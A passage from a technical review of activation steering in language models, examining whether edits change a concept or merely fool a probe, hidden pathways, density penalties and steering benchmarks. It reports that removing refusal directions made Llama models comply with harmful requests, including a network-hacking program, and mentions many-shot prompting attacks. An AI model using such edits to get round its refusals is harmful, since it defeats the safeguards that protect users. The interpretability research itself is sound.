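so two of them determine the third. None of them uses the covariance of natural activations. As a test for probe-fooling they are biased the wrong way, because they favour short edits, such as those along a linear probe's weights.

The numbers would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as how much the representation of a point normally differs between similar maps. An edit of 25% would be alarming if that difference were typically 5%, but modest if it were 60%. Checks from recourse research, such as the distance to the nearest natural activations of the target class, provide this kind of comparison.

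Askari and colleagues ran a separate experiment that is a more convincing check because it doesn't edit activations. They moved points on the map to shorten the later part of the alternative route, and LEHD again shifted towards that route. Lengthening that part, or moving points at random, made no meaningful difference. The model computed all its activations from real maps, so an unnatural edit can't explain this result. The result supports the conclusion that LEHD looks ahead, but it doesn't show that the steered activations resembled those from the altered maps.

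### The missing comparison

A direct test of these remedies would use one expressive probe to compute two edits to the same activations, one with a penalty for leaving the natural distribution and one without. Both edits would reach the same probe score, and a judge who didn't know which edit produced which text would grade the results. None of the studies described here includes this test.

Several experiments come close. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions, which amounts to varying a density penalty, and measured behaviour, but they used only a linear probe. Gemou and colleagues added a distance penalty to their search, but had no later behaviour to observe. The search for the "bird" vector used an expressive probe with and without a penalty, but the penalty discouraged changes in the output. The case for constraining edits against expressive probes therefore rests on the geometry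 and on experiments with simpler edits. Once a researcher has a multi-layer probe and a density model, the objective takes only a few lines of code, so the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

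## Whether a natural-looking activation is enough

Whether an activation stays within the natural distribution does not reliably show whether an edit changed the concept or only fooled the probe. Density penalties, denoising and curved paths all assume that it does. But edits that do change the concept also produce activations the model would never compute by itself, and an activation can look ordinary at the edited layer while later layers do something they never do on real text.

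### Steering that works also leaves the natural distribution

Othello-GPT was an early counterexample, since it still predicted the next moves correctly after researchers edited its activations to represent boards that no legal game reaches. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove the much more general result that, under certain conditions, no prompt produces the same activation as steering.

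A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points. Steering shifts one of these points by the steering vector v, and a prompt can reproduce the result only if the shifted point lands exactly on another reachable point.

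For a random v, this would be extremely unlikely. But a mean difference is computed from the model's own activations, which might make it happen systematically. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing in. So they only need to find one choice of weights that makes the distance nonzero, and they construct one for each way two prompts can differ.

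The result covers random vectors and mean differences computed from at least two texts on each side. Someone could still choose v to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the activations would differ at the next.

The proofs assume random starting weights, a finite number of training steps, a smooth activation function such as GELU, and exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. For mean differences, the proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in all the texts on one side. Many chat models violate this because every prompt starts with the same marker, but the proof seems to need the assumption only to rule out very unusual sets of texts.

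The theorems concern whether a steered activation exactly matches a reachable one, so they apply equally to a steering vector a billionth as long as an activation and to one that turns the text into gibberish. Edits that change the concept and edits that only fool the probe both leave the set of reachable activations, so leaving that set doesn't distinguish them. The theorems don't establish how far steered activations are from natural ones, which is what a density penalty measures.

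Mishra and colleagues measured distances between steered and natural activations in three small chat models. They removed the refusal direction for ten harmful requests and added an "evil" vector for ten other questions. They then ran SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

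In one case, steering made Llama-3.2-1B comply with a request for a program to hack into a secure network. The natural activations closest to the steered ones, among those SipIt compared, came almost entirely from the same request, which Llama normally refuses. A nearest-neighbour check would have grouped the steered activations with refusals, even though the steering worked.

They also tried to get the steered behaviour from a prompt. With 32 or more examples of harmful questions and answers before the request, Llama often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This is weaker evidence, because dozens of examples change much more about an activation than willingness to comply. Even when Llama copied a steered reply word for word, its activations didn't match the steered ones.

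Steering can work where a prompt-based attack fails. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its activations refused all 572 harmful requests, even when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Here". Steering made it comply with 91% of them. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these replies may have been useless.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

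If edits that work also leave the natural distribution, we need to know when leaving it matters. Grant, Han and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions, including mean differences, move activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from each other. Some divergence is hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

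In their terms, divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. In a second example, with invented numbers, natural activations lie near (1, 1) and (4, 4), and later layers use only the sign of the second number. Copying that number from the first activation to the second gives (4, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because 1 and 4 are both positive.

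A "harmless" divergence is one that doesn't undermine a claim about how the model works. It can still fool a probe if the probe's weights respond to v. A working edit can also contain a component that later layers ignore, and a density penalty would penalize the edit for that component.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues show how even a mean difference can do this. Their small network turns an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) into three values:

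- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
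| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both B activations into A. It changes the first through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on, and the second through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A.

Grant and colleagues note that projecting the edited activation onto the line between the two natural A activations removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But the projection sends both edited activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so it also removes the success that came through unit 1. The midpoint between two natural A activations isn't classified as A, so moving an edited activation towards the middle of a class can undo the edit.

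A hidden pathway may also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add to the network an answer C that depends partly on a number supplied by the context. After the edit, the network switches to C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas an unedited network would not switch at any number below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts where the number was below 0.75 would miss this effect.

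They propose a loss that discourages divergence, and test it with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a direction by copying an activation's value along it from one run of the model to another, and adjusting the direction until the answers change as intended. For each edited activation h′, the researchers average natural activations that have the properties h′ should have. With t for this average, they add

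½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t)

to the training loss, multiplied by a weight. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights reduced the divergence without making the edits less successful. On synthetic data, a version limited to the dimensions that affect the answer cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and that less divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of a hidden pathway.

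### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in 2023 and 2024. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences that introduced two people, one of whom then gave something to the other, and GPT-2 had to name the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that cut GPT-2's preference for the right name by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the cut fell to 13.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing relevant.

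They also used DAS successfully on the activation that passes from layer to layer. The direction they found there reversed the preference and changed the predicted name in 74.8% of cases, and removing its irrelevant part made little difference. They consider edits to this activation safer because all earlier information about the token has to pass through it.

Wu and colleagues reran the search and got similar success rates, about 70% in the main activation and 4% in the feed-forward layer, but interpreted them differently. They see the 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that a large percentage cut in the model's preference for the right name can leave its behaviour unchanged. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and an edit lowers this to 50.25%, the preference falls by about 50%. They also argue that natural activations usually vary in directions the next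 layer ignores, so a good steering direction may contain such a component, and losing some effect when it is removed doesn't make the direction an illusion.

The 50.5% example is correct but far from the actual case. GPT-2 typically started with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so a 47% cut in the log odds would leave roughly 6 to 1. That is a substantial shift, even though it rarely changed the answer. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

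Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which DAS made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one answer, so Wu and colleagues find its success unsurprising and doubt that it would work for other facts. The criticism is fair, but it also supports the warning that a search can produce the right output without finding how the model stores a fact.

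### Planting the hidden pathways

The argument was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful edits in a real model had used the wrong pathway, meaning a computation that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Liu and Chen solved this by planting pathways themselves. They study the converse of probe-fooling, where an edit changes the output as intended but through the wrong pathway.

They tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In a layer above the edit, they planted 24 units, each computing

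a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the layer's input and u is a direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt, so the units stay silent on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes x beyond that value switches a unit on, and the unit can then tip the model towards one of the answers.

Liu and Chen tested whether a successful edit depended on the pathway by switching off the planted units and checking whether the intended answer disappeared. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including mean differences at many strengths, directions found by DAS, and complete replacements of the activation.

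Among the successful edits, the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying those that used the wrong pathway. On the gender task its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, where 0.5 is chance. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine change often takes a larger one. The Mahalanobis distance, used in the simplest density penalties, scored 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 but never above chance in Qwen.

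Across all edits, including failed ones, the nearest-neighbour distance helps somewhat to identify those dominated by a planted pathway, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. It stops helping once a researcher keeps only the edits that produced the right answer.

### A test in the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the layers after the edit. Suppose an edit makes the model answer "she". For every later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts where the answer is "she". They rerun the edited model with each neuron confined to its range and measure how much the margin between "she" and "he" shrinks. The score is that decrease divided by a typical natural margin. A high score means the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur when the model answers "she" naturally.

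The test can't detect probe-fooling. If an edit doesn't affect later layers, there is no unusual activity to remove and the score is zero. A low score is therefore informative only if the edit has changed the output.

Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. Three are visible in individual neurons: new units, extra input to one existing neuron, and extra input to 64 of them. The fourth spreads the input over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual. The table gives the range of AUROCs for identifying wrong-pathway successes across both tasks and all four models.

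| Measure | Visible in single neurons | Every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance at the edit | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the edit | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Distance from natural activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Confining later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also restoring natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

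Visible pathways score high partly because Liu and Chen designed them to produce the out-of-range activity that the test removes, and they regard these scores as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are more informative, and none of the tests handled them reliably. Confining the neurons scored at most 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. The version in the last row first projects each layer's activity onto patterns found in similar natural runs. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but on the gender task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

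### Optimised edits seek out the planted pathways

A hidden pathway matters more if edits often find it. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, whose own mechanism was easier to use, and 17 to 76% in the larger models. When they barred DAS from the main directions of natural variation and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways.

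Optimising for behaviour instead of a probe's score doesn't prevent this failure, because DAS is trained on the model's answers and still fails this way. Wurgaft and colleagues found that optimising for natural outputs led back towards natural activations, but they searched only a small subspace and had to match a whole distribution over answers. Liu and Chen's version of DAS only had to change the preference between two words.

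In GPT-2, they added a penalty to DAS that grows as activity in later layers departs from what is natural for the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that came mainly through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The optimiser could evidently use the model's own mechanism when the penalty discouraged the shortcut. When they barred DAS from the main directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. They haven't tested the penalty in larger models.

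### How often it happens in unmodified models

These results show what can happen if a convenient hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often models contain one. Liu and Chen searched the unmodified models for successes where out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For standard interventions, such cases made up at most 0.8% of successes on any task. Even when they barred DAS from using the largest direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes were like this. They conclude that the genuine information probably extends beyond a few main directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

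Qwen was the exception. With one or four main directions barred, 30 to 32% of DAS's successes on verb agreement and 12 to 14% on gender depended on out-of-range activity. All of them came from edits at the last token. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't switch off a pathway they didn't plant, and later layers may react to the confinement itself.

The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. When the researchers applied the same criterion to planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-pathway successes for visible pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. They also edited only the main activation that passes between layers, which Makelov and colleagues had considered the safer place to edit. The results therefore provide little evidence about edits inside a feed-forward layer, where the original dispute began.

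### Checks made only at the edited layer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contains a typical check of whether edited activations look natural. The researchers edited activations in Gemma 3 in three ways and compared them with the unedited activations. The cosine similarities were above 0.99, and the length ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10. As a baseline, they also compared pairs of natural activations at the same position. The middle 90% of cosine similarities lay between 0.997 and 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios lay between 0.90 and 1.11.

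The stated bound on the cosine is looser than the natural range, since 0.992 would satisfy it and still be unusual. The bigger problem is that nearly all natural pairs have a cosine close to 1, so the measure is barely affected by whatever differs between them, including the model's confidence. Their better argument is that the edits moved activations about equally far at every position but affected the output at only one, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts from that position, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that an edit using such a pathway could look more natural than a genuine edit.

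A researcher can make such a check more informative by repeating it in later layers and comparing the edited run with natural runs that gave the same answer. Confining the later neurons then tests whether their unusual activity matters. This works for choices such as "he" or "she", where it is clear which natural runs to compare. For a steered essay or conversation, the researcher would first have to decide which natural texts count as having the same output. Liu and Chen's test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another part of the text.

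## What evaluations of steered behaviour show

Few studies record both the probe's score and the model's text for the same edits, so there is no reliable figure for how often the two disagree. Evaluations show that a near-perfect probe score can accompany only a small change in the text, and that some concepts are easy for a probe to detect but hard to steer. It is usually harder to tell whether the edit fooled the probe, was too weak, or changed something the task doesn't depend on.

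### A score of 0.9999 and a modest change in the text

Gao and colleagues measured both. They edited 18 to 26 layers in turn, using a formula that almost guarantees the probe will output the target value, which was 0.9999 when steering toward the concept and 0.0001 when steering away from it.

They ran 100 neutral film-review prompts with three random seeds each, and a judge model scored the intended sentiment in each output from 1 to 10, with the method hidden. The average score was 1.74 without steering and 2.88 with it. Another way of computing the direction, with its strength set by the same rule, reached only 2.14. Both edits aimed at the same probe target, but the first raised the score almost three times as much as the second, and even that gain was only 1.1 points out of a possible 9.

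These averages cover only 160 of the 300 cases, because Gao and colleagues dropped every case where any of the compared outputs was invalid. Steering may have broken many of the dropped texts, and the high quality scores (about 7.9) cover only the rest.

The text did move in the intended direction, so this is a weak success rather than probe-fooling, though the probe's score made it look like a complete one. Without random directions for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the change any push of that size would have caused.

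The target of 0.9999 may also have been too easy to reach. On neutral prompts, the method skipped the edit in 35% of the combinations of layer and prompt when steering towards hate speech, and in 46% when steering away from it, because the probe's output already met the target. If these were unedited activations, as Gao and colleagues describe them, the probes gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1 for about four-fifths of activations from supposedly neutral prompts. Edits at earlier layers may account for some of the skipped cases. One of the printed examples of steering towards hate speech is a sentence about how diverse perspectives make society more inclusive. A single example proves little, but this one is hard to reconcile with 26 probes all giving hate speech a probability of 99.99%.

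### AxBench

That comparison involved two directions and one kind of text. Pres and colleagues, among others, complained in 2024 that steering benchmarks compared only a few methods at toy scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues responded in *AXBENCH* (2025) with a much larger comparison, using 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote a training set of 144 examples.

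AxBench scores detection and steering separately. For detection, each method scores every token of a new text, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. AxBench then computes the AUROC from these text scores. Some negative examples are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about savings banks when the concept is river banks.

For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method edits its activations. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

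overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

In AxBench, an answer with a concept score of 1 and full marks on the other two scores gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An edit that only fools a probe therefore gets zero, because the concept never appears in the text, but so does an edit that produces gibberish. The separate scores are needed to tell these two failures apart. AxBench also chooses each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and scores the method on the other half, so a method gets no credit for a strength that happened to suit the test instructions.

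The mean difference was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting came first, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

ReFT-r1, a new method, did well at both detection and steering. It learns a single direction and uses it for both tasks. During training, the method adds the direction to the model's activations on texts that contain the concept, with a strength that depends on the highest detection scores. It then adjusts the direction to make those texts more likely. The loss therefore depends on how the edit affects the model's output, unlike the loss for an ordinary probe.

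AxBench shows that a method's rank at detecting concepts poorly predicts its rank at steering. Prompting worked, so the models could generally express these concepts when asked. Wu and colleagues can therefore attribute low steering scores to the edits rather than to the models' abilities. AxBench's detection scores come from ordinary texts, so they don't measure how often edits fool probes.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

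*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* studies a target that is harder to define. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times. If at least six answers to a question were right, the study labels any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a mistake on a question the model usually gets right.

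A linear probe at layer 17 distinguished these mistakes from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing them from other mistakes was much harder. Accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind of mistake.

The study then used 1,273 new questions to test 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the activations, including mean differences, probe weights and edits at several layers. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the layer-17 probe raised it by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise, and doubling the strength lowered it by 3.8. Steering along a direction pointing from mistakes in general towards correct answers lowered it by 12.1.

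A weak edit is unlikely to explain why steering failed to improve the answers. At a typical strength, the edit was about 17% as long as the activation. In three conditions the study examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers without improving them. When the same code added a refusal direction, refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests, so the edits were affecting the model.

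The model also seems to use something along the overthinking direction. Deleting that direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions, tested on 300 questions, raised it by 0.3 points on average. However, a version of the deletion that accounts for how activations normally vary lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which could be noise.

The remaining possibility is probe-fooling. The study doesn't report probe scores for the edited activations, but adding a probe's weights to the activations must have raised its score. Those edits therefore raised the score for "correct" without producing more correct answers, which fits the definition of probe-fooling.

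But correctness is an odd concept to steer towards. Making a subject plural requires much the same change in every sentence, whereas the correct answer may be B for one question and D for the next, and a fixed vector contains no information about which letter is right. The probe may have learned to detect something that accompanies correct answers, such as a smooth line of reasoning, and adding more of that would not supply the answer.

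The study's explanation is that the signal is entangled with computation the task needs. Its evidence is that 88% of the overthinking direction is shared with other kinds of error. This is weak evidence because the shared direction is the average of three differences between correct and wrong answers, so the overlap mainly shows that different kinds of mistake look alike. The deletion experiment supports the explanation better.

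A nonlinear edit did slightly better. It used a small network trained to move the activations of these mistakes towards the average for correct answers. The edit halved the distance to that average but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, because it corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong.

Prompting, which did well in AxBench, didn't help here either, so the failure is not specific to steering. The best of ten prompts raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and asking the model to criticise its own answer lowered it by 5.9. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised it by 7.4. The model often contained the information needed to answer correctly, but neither an instruction nor a fixed edit reliably produced the correct answer in a single attempt. A correctness probe was still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Dropping the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores left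 the rest 72.3% correct, an improvement of 5.5 points.

### Losses on paper and bets that did not change

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* tests whether Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction and uses it when placing bets. The researchers took the mean difference at layer 18 across 756 pairs of matching prompts, one about a settled outcome and the other about an open one.

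The direction worked well as a probe. The settled version scored higher in 91% of another 756 pairs. The researchers tested steering on prompts that asked for a bet or an investment choice. On 324 pairs of this kind, the share fell to 81%, and the average gap between the two versions was only a third as large.

They steered Gemma on 648 such prompts and asked it for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both was zero at every steering strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the other way. About a quarter of the prompts dropped out of the comparison because at least one response was unusable.

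The edit may simply have been too weak. The researchers argue that even a weak edit should have moved the bets in opposite directions, but a weak effect can easily disappear in noise, and the results have no confidence intervals. The pushes ranged from 50 to 150 units. If these are the same units as the readings, the strongest push was only about as large as the natural gap on the betting prompts, and about a third of the gap on the training prompts. The edit also acted at one layer and only on the latest token.

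The most likely explanation is that Gemma doesn't base its bets on the distinction. In matched pairs, the size of the gap along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in wagers (r = 0.07) or risk levels (r = 0.00). In a separate experiment on 25 models, wagers rose with the size of the settled losses described in the prompt, the opposite of the human pattern.

There is also some evidence that the probe was not fooled. When the researchers asked Gemma to label each scenario, it chose "realized" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% when steered towards "settled" and 12.0% when steered the other way. Steering seems to have slightly shifted Gemma's judgement of the concept itself. The evidence is weak because this run used a slightly different steering direction and some prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice.

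### When readability does predict steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict these studies. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a measure of linear readability predicted how well steering with the mean difference would work. In all five models tested, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

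But the reader here is not a trained probe. The measure uses the logit lens, which sends an activation from a middle layer straight to the model's output step, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

readability at layer ℓ = share of prompts where the top token of C(h(ℓ)) is the correct answer

C rescales the activation and multiplies it by the model's output matrix. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the activation counts as readable if C already ranks "France" first.

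This helps predict steering because the edit passes through the same output step. Much of a vector v added at a late layer may reach the end intact. If C were linear, the edit would change the logits by

C(h + v) − C(h) = C(v)

so v works when C(v) favours the intended word. C is only approximately linear, but Billa found that the weight C(v) gave to the intended word did correlate with the effect of steering (0.73 to 0.84 in three models). High readability means that activations at that layer already separate the possible answers in the way the output step needs.

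The accuracy of trained probes did not show where steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, they classified with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers did nothing. For the five concept families that Billa examined layer by layer, logit-lens readability was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, where steering began to work. This supports the distinction between what a probe can detect and what the model uses.

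The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because concepts with no readability had almost no steering effect, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Among concepts with readability above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Readability did not always predict the steering effect. For grammatical gender, readability was 0.50, but steering added only about one percentage point to the probability of "she", which was already about 40%. For geography, steering at the layer with the highest readability had only 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

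Readability measured this way predicts a change in the output, which isn't necessarily a change in the concept. When Billa steered Gemma towards "Paris" at layer 22, Gemma completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The edit may have made the word "Paris" more likely without changing how Gemma represents Big Ben. The tests also measured only single-word answers. Politeness and honesty have no single word whose logit would reveal them, so the measure needs adapting before it can be used to learn much about them.

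The medical study applied a related check to its overthinking direction by sending it through the output matrix at layer 16. This gave tokens such as "Knight" and "hra", which are unrelated to medicine or correctness. By Billa's argument, there was little reason to expect the direction to steer the answers.

### A test for probe-fooling

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested steering on whole stories. They trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relationships between characters, then steered along a probe's weights while the model wrote. For comparison, they also steered in the opposite direction and in a random one. Another model, given no information about how each story had been produced, labelled the events.

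Steering OLMo-3.1-32B at higher strengths moved the share of such events as intended in both directions, with some loss of quality. As in other cases, better probes did not mean better steering. Probes predicted upcoming events better in Gemma-4-31B than in OLMo, but steering Gemma gave no comparable control in a pilot with 30 stories per condition.

A full test for probe-fooling would start with open-ended prompts that don't mention the concept. As in AxBench, the researcher would use half to choose the steering strength and half to measure the results. They would then compare the probe's edit with no steering, the mean difference, random directions, and a prompt that asks for the concept.

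Comparing the probe's direction with one random direction is not enough, because random edits vary in their effects. In the medical study, deleting each of ten random directions changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.3 points, so a single one could have looked like a small benefit or a small harm. If the probe's direction is no better than random, it will still beat all 19 of 19 random directions one time in 20, so 19 is a sensible minimum.

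For a fair comparison, the edits should have side effects of the same size on unrelated text, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. A probe-fooling edit may have almost no side effect at ordinary strengths because later layers barely respond to it, so matching the other edits would require a very high strength. The researcher should therefore also report results at the strength where the probe first reaches its target.

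A judge who doesn't know which condition produced each text should score the concept, instruction following and fluency separately. The judge should read the text itself, because K-Steering's largest gain, as measured by a separate classifier, disappeared when GPT-4o-mini compared the texts.

Leaving broken texts out of an evaluation, as Gao and colleagues did, hides the damage steering does. Jung and colleagues kept them and counted a story with no events as having no social events, so steering away from social events could look successful just because the stories were broken. Reporting the share of broken texts separately avoids both problems.

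These are the results to expect under four explanations:

| Measurement | Concept changed | Probe fooled | Edit too weak | Task doesn't depend on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the probe behind the edit | High | High | Slightly raised | High |
| Held-out probe a few layers later | High | Low, unless it makes the same mistake | Slightly raised | High |
| Intended behaviour, compared with random directions | Clearly more | No more at any strength | More as strength increases | No more |
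| Fluency | Good | Good until the push is extreme | Good | Good |
| Side effect when the probe reaches its target | Some | Often almost none | Target not reached | Varies |
| Mean difference at the same side effect | Usually works | Usually works | May need more strength | Doesn't work |
| Prompt that supplies the concept | Works | Works | Works | Doesn't change the behaviour |

The clearest sign that steering has fooled the probe would be a high probe score and fluent text that shows no more of the concept than text from random edits, at every steering strength until fluency breaks down. Either a prompt or mean-difference steering must also produce the behaviour, because otherwise the model may be unable to produce it or the task may not depend on the concept. A low held-out probe score would strengthen the case for fooling, but a high one would not rule it out.

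Failing to find a difference is also not enough to show that steered texts contain no more of the concept. If the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on 100 texts per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so a real effect of 10 points could easily be missed. With 400 texts per condition, the standard error is at most 3.5 points. The researcher should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. The medical study did this with a limit of 2.5 points, and the 90% interval for one of its main edits ran from −2.4 to +2.0.
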